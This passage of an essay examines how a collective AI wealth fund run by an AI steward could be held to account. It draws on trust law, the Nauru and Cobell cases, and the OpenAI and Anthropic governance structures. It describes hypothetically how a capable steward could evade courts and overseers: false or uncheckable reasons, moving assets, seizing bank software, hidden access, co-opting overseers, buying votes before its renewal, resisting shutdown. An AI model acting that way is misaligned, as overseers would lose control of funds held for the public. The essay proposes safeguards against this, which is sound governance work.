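Politics seems to have mattered more than the right to sue. The two funds that kept their capital, Norway's and Alaska's, belong to people who elect the government in charge of the money, and neither depends on an enforceable trust. But five cases are too few to prove much, and Norway and Alaska also had far more oil than Banaba had phosphate. Elections were not enough in Nauru, where voters could have removed the politicians who were spending their savings. A hard limit on withdrawals, like the one in Alaska's constitution, might have helped, but Nauru would still have needed another way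 to pay its bills.

A country that replaced most of its workers with AI could end up closer to Nauru than to Norway. Governments get much of their revenue by taxing wages. If wages collapsed, a national AI fund might have to pay for schools and hospitals as well as dividends, and a bad year for AI companies would reduce both tax revenue and the fund's value. Politicians would be under the most pressure to spend the capital when it was worth least. The government would have to set the limit on withdrawals early, while it still had other income.

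Legal rights did achieve something. Without the 1994 statute, Cobell's group would have had a much weaker case, and their settlement was far larger than what the Banabans received. Rights matter most to people who cannot win elections, including future generations and nearly everyone who would benefit from a global fund.

If the US government held such a fund, a farmer in Kenya would depend on a Congress she could not vote for, much as the Banabans depended on ministers in London. Under Benvenisti's theory, Congress should listen to her, but she could not sue. If a statute let her sue, a later Congress could repeal it. A treaty with its own court would be harder to undo. But Nauru could use the International Court of Justice only because it was a state, and the seabed treaty gives ordinary people no way to bring a claim. The farmer would therefore need a treaty that let her, or someone independent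 of her government, go to court.

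## Who could hold an AI steward to account?

If the farmer in Kenya gets such a treaty and wins her case against the fund, the ruling will help her only if the steward has to obey the judge. Trust law is based on the assumption that every trustee does. If Maya complains about Tom, a court can order him to produce his papers. It can also freeze the rent account, remove him and put the flat in somebody else's name. Judges have done much the same to far more powerful trustees, including those of the Bishop Estate, though sometimes very slowly.

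A court can do most of this without Tom's cooperation, as long as banks and registries follow its orders instead of his. The judge sends the freezing order to the bank, and the land registry can change the title without Tom's signature.

Some trustees are beyond a court's reach. In 1998 an American judge ordered a couple accused of fraud to bring back money from a trust they had set up in the Cook Islands. The trustee there refused to send it, so the judge jailed the couple. A court could face a similar problem with an AI steward that directly controls a fund's accounts. A judge could jail the developer's managers, but they might no longer be able to get the money back.

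### When the steward is more capable than its overseers

Judges know much less about surgery or investing than the surgeons and fund managers whose cases they decide, so they rely on expert witnesses to say whether an operation or an investment was sensible. But if an AI steward were a better investor than any human, the only witnesses with comparable ability would be other AI systems, which might share its flaws.

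Greater ability would affect each of the court's powers differently:

| Power | What the court needs | How a very capable steward could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Records that explain the decision | It gives reasons that are false or too complex to check |
| Freeze | A bank that obeys the court | It moves the assets first, or gains control of the bank's software |
| Remove | A way to cut off the steward's access | It keeps a hidden way in, or wins over the people who could cut it off |
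| Replace | A successor who can do the job | Nobody else understands the fund well enough to run it |

An overseer less capable than the AI steward will have the most trouble inspecting and replacing it, because both require understanding what the steward does. Freezing its accounts or removing it depends mainly on who controls the accounts and passwords. A bank clerk, for example, can refuse a transfer without understanding the investment behind it. A less capable overseer can therefore keep some power, provided the steward never gains control of the systems used to block transfers.

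### How well outsiders can check AI now

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, interviewed 25 experts about oversight. Its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes three methods: auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating after something goes wrong. In December the institute reported that leading models were becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning, which overseers had relied on for signs of misconduct. A trustee who recorded his decisions but not his reasons would cause a similar problem.

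Outsiders have also checked what an AI company claims about its own models. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. In May 2026, METR expected Anthropic to publish a revised version, so the review seems to have had some effect. But METR relied on non-public material that Anthropic had agreed to share, whereas a court could have demanded it.

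In October 2026 METR reviewed a later claim by Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and training. This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and a fund would presumably choose a capable model as its steward.

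### The OpenAI Foundation

Two AI companies already have bodies meant to put humanity's interests ahead of investors'. People run both bodies, and neither holds a fund for everyone, but they show what happens when a small group has the legal power to control a much stronger organisation.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a for-profit company to raise money. It completed a restructuring in October 2025, and the non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the foundation owns about a quarter of the company. At the $800 billion valuation Elon Musk's side used in his lawsuit, that stake is worth about $200 billion. The foundation also appoints all the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety.

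The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's charity, and they allowed the company's restructuring on conditions. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider the mission and ignore shareholders' profits. OpenAI's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before major changes to its governance.

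These are strong powers on paper, but nearly every director of the foundation also sits on the company's board. Gioino (2026) discusses this overlap in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, an article on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. Fried thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the conditions if the conditions made it harder to sell shares to the public. How strict they remain would then depend on who holds those two offices.

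The non-profit had tested its control in November 2023, when its directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were entitled to remove him but had no workable way to replace him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board took him back. Directors who had worried about safety lost their seats.

An AI steward could end up in Altman's position without threatening anyone. Everyone on a commission would know it was reckless to switch the steward off on Friday if no other system could pay 340 million Americans on Monday.

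Fried concludes more broadly that guardians who override investors tend to hurt their own cause. His other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to end an Israeli company's licence. The following year the parent company, Unilever, overruled them and gave the licensee permanent rights. The evidence is thin, since by Gioino's count only three companies have ever had such guardians, and nobody knows how safe OpenAI would be now if its board had done nothing in 2023. But both boards acted without a plan for the other side's response, and a fund's overseers could learn from that.

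### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued Altman, OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust, arguing that they had turned a charity into a commercial business. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that he wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone.

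The case was decided on whether Musk had sued within a three-year deadline. OpenAI said he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. After three weeks of evidence, nine jurors sided with OpenAI in less than two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims.

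No court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, said he planned to appeal, but the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact.

The deadline for legal challenges matters when a trustee's purpose changes gradually. People tolerate each small step, and by the time the overall change is obvious, it may be too late to challenge the early ones. An AI steward that kept interpreting its charter more broadly could benefit in the same way. Deadlines exist partly because memories fade and papers disappear, but that reason is weaker when a system can log everything it does. A fund's founding statute could therefore suspend the deadline while the steward remains in office.

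Musk was also an odd person to defend the public's interest, because he owned a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Musk may still have had a good claim, but the public should not have to rely on a rich competitor to sue when a fund is held for everyone.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has the narrower power to choose most of the company's directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes how this has worked since the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. The trust elects four of the seven directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three.

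Anthropic's trust has five trustee positions. The trustees, who include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic argues that people with no financial interest in the company can weigh the public's interests against those of stockholders. It also wanted experts in AI safety, national security and public policy to have a say when its decisions could affect people far beyond the company.

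Directors chosen by the trust have not always held a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of them resigned in May and that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break most ties. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the public share filing also denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

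If the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust neglected their job, the public could not easily intervene. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's original design as the company's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust agreement lets the company enforce the trust, along with stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. They would have good reason to sue trustees who were too strict with the company, but very little reason to sue trustees who were too lenient.

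The lawyers also describe a "failsafe" that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The majority required would grow over time. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Without the exact thresholds, outsiders could not tell how many investors would be needed to overrule it.

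Fried considers the same failsafe the best part of the design, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will not go too far. But he is mainly asking whether the arrangement can last, while Stein-Perlman is asking whether it could stop something dangerous and very profitable. On that question Stein-Perlman has the better argument, because investors are most likely to use the failsafe when a lot of money is at stake, which is also when the public would most need the trustees to hold firm.

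In October 2026, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other shareholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still called the trust opaque on 22 October. Four days later, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out the founders' share and a new class of employee shares that vote on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people the trustees are supposed to check now hold much of the power to override them.

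The trustees also have more ordinary ties to the company. In January Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, had joined the trust. He left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trustees must also notify a board committee of new appointments, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company, but a fund could avoid such doubts by barring its overseers from working for the steward's developer for several years after they leave.

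### A funded enforcer

Anthropic's trust has no enforcer to act for the public, but a collective fund could appoint one. The enforcer would need a secure income. If it received 0.01% of a $7 trillion fund's assets each year, it would have $700 million, enough for a large staff of lawyers, accountants and engineers, and for AI systems from developers with no link to the steward. The enforcer should be able to read all the steward's records and ask a court to freeze the fund's assets.

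Appointing an enforcer would deal with the problem that nobody sues over $9. It would also make missed deadlines less likely, because somebody would be watching from the start. But the enforcer could still become lazy or too friendly with the people who run the fund. Having two enforcers, chosen by different bodies and each free to sue alone, would make that less dangerous, though the fund would probably face more weak lawsuits.

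Even an energetic enforcer could lose in court because it could not prove that a very complicated decision was wrong. The charter could put the burden of proof on the steward, so that a court would block any major decision that independent experts could not follow. The fund would then miss some good investments that only the steward understood, but that seems acceptable because losing a little growth would harm beneficiaries much less than losing the fund.

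### Separate custody, investment and payment

Bernard Madoff's fraud lasted for decades partly because his own firm held his clients' accounts and wrote their statements. Large funds usually avoid this by having an independent bank, called a custodian, hold the assets. A collective fund could go further and have a third organisation pay the people listed in a register that the steward cannot edit, leaving the steward to decide only what to buy and sell.

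The custodian could also limit how much money leaves the fund each day. A limit of 0.02% would allow $1.4 billion a day from a $7 trillion fund. A 5% yearly payout, spread evenly over the year, needs about $960 million a day, so normal payments would go through. If a steward started stealing and the overseers took 30 days to notice, the steward could take at most about $42 billion, or 0.6% of the fund. Overseers less clever than the steward could still limit the loss, as long as they noticed the theft in time.

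A daily limit would not stop the steward from losing money through trades. The steward could pay an accomplice $100 billion for shares worth $10 billion. The custodian could block most such deals by accepting only publicly traded assets bought at close to the market price, but it could do little about ordinary bad judgement. Separate custody also would not control how the steward votes the fund's shares, so the founders might give the voting rights to people.

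The separation would fail if all three organisations relied on the same AI model, or if the steward could break into the custodian's systems. The custodian could require two people to approve very large transfers offline. This would be slow, but a day's delay would rarely harm a fund meant to last for centuries.

### Authority that lapses unless renewed

Removing a trustee usually requires showing that the trustee has done something wrong or cannot do the job. Overseers who suspect an AI steward but do not understand it may never be able to show either. If its appointment expired every two years, they would not need to, because the custodian would stop accepting its instructions on the expiry date unless the overseers had decided to keep it.

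Anthropic's founders have accepted a version of this. Their special share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The one-year terms of Anthropic's trustees are a weaker version, because the trustees themselves decide who stays.

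Expiry dates would not help a fund that had no alternative steward. Its overseers would renew the steward every time, for the same reason that OpenAI's board took Altman back. So the fund should keep a replacement ready, for instance by letting another developer's system manage a tenth of the assets. If that system earned one percentage point a year less than the main steward, the fund would lose $7 billion a year, or 0.1% of its value. In return, the overseers could refuse to renew the main steward, knowing that another system could do the job.

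Short terms also have a drawback, because a steward seeking renewal may try to look good every two years. It might avoid investments that take a decade to pay off, or hide a loss until after the renewal decision. Overseers could reduce this risk by judging the steward against ten- or twenty-year targets, but they would have to accept some bad years from a good steward.

### Outside audit

An audit of the money is much easier to trust than an audit of the AI system. An accountant can compare the custodian's records with the payments people received, and this comparison doesn't get harder as the AI becomes more capable. If 1% of payments were wrong, a random check of 500 would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one error. If only one payment in a million were wrong, the chance would be 0.05%, so the auditor should also check every unusually large payment. The Cobell case showed that funding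 for such checks must be protected from a legislature that doesn't want them done.

Auditing the model is harder. An auditor would want to know whether it favours its developer's shares, how it behaves when it detects no monitoring, and whether it would resist shutdown. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could give only a tentative answer to a related question about the company's models. A fund's auditor would at least need the right to choose its own tests, run them on the exact model in use, and publish the results.

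Neither audit would prevent a loss by itself, because an auditor reports after the event and somebody else has to act on the report. An auditor's doubts can still be useful if the charter sets out their consequences in advance. For example, the founders could specify that the steward's daily limits fall by half for as long as the auditor is not confident in the model.

### Removal by an independent body

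The steward should have nothing to offer the overseers who can dismiss it. This is hard to arrange because a steward with $7 trillion could invest in an overseer's home state or vote to put a former overseer on a company's board. Overseers could be paid from ordinary taxes and agree not to work for any company the fund invests in. In a fund like the one Sanders proposes, that agreement would rule out jobs at most of the large AI companies, so some good candidates would refuse to serve.

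A national fund also pays the entire electorate. A steward that could set the yearly payment could raise it just before a vote on its own future to win voters' support. This is a reason to set the payment by a fixed formula that the steward cannot change.

An oversight body's source of advice can be as much of a problem as its source of money. If the body relies on the steward to evaluate itself, the evaluation will probably be very favorable. But without any advice, the body's members will know too little to judge the steward, so they would need their own analysts and an AI system from another developer.

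Members who are unsure will hesitate to dismiss a system that millions of people depend on, so a temporary suspension should be easier than permanent removal. In a body of seven, three votes might suspend the steward for 60 days, while removal would take five. During a suspension, the fund would keep its investments and continue to pay people by the formula. A false alarm would then do little harm, and members could act on a suspicion they could not yet prove. The main drawback is that a government unhappy with how the steward voted its shares would need to win over only three members to suspend it.

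### Shares instead of a trust

Ruth could avoid all of this by giving Maya the flat. A fund could likewise divide its assets among the public and close. An equal split of $7 trillion would give each person alive about $840. There would then be no steward to disobey a court and no fund for politicians to raid later.

If everyone were given shares in AI companies, many people would sell them quickly, as Russians did with their privatization vouchers, and anyone born after the handout would get nothing. People with only a few shares rarely vote them, so the companies' managers would answer to almost nobody. A public commission might vote the shares badly, but it could at least block a plan that most people opposed.

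A compromise would be to give each person a share of the fund, which they could not sell but could move from one steward to another. Native American tribes have a similar right over the money that the US government holds for them. A steward that people stopped trusting would lose its assets without anyone going to court. Later generations would be included if each share passed to a newborn when its owner died. A growing population would still need new shares, which would make everyone's share slightly smaller.

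This would work only if people paid attention and had a real choice. Sweden lets workers choose who invests part of their state pension, and most new savers stay in the default fund. The stewards on offer might also be copies of a few models from the same two or three companies. Children could not choose, so a six-year-old like Maya would still need somebody like Tom, and a court that could remove him.
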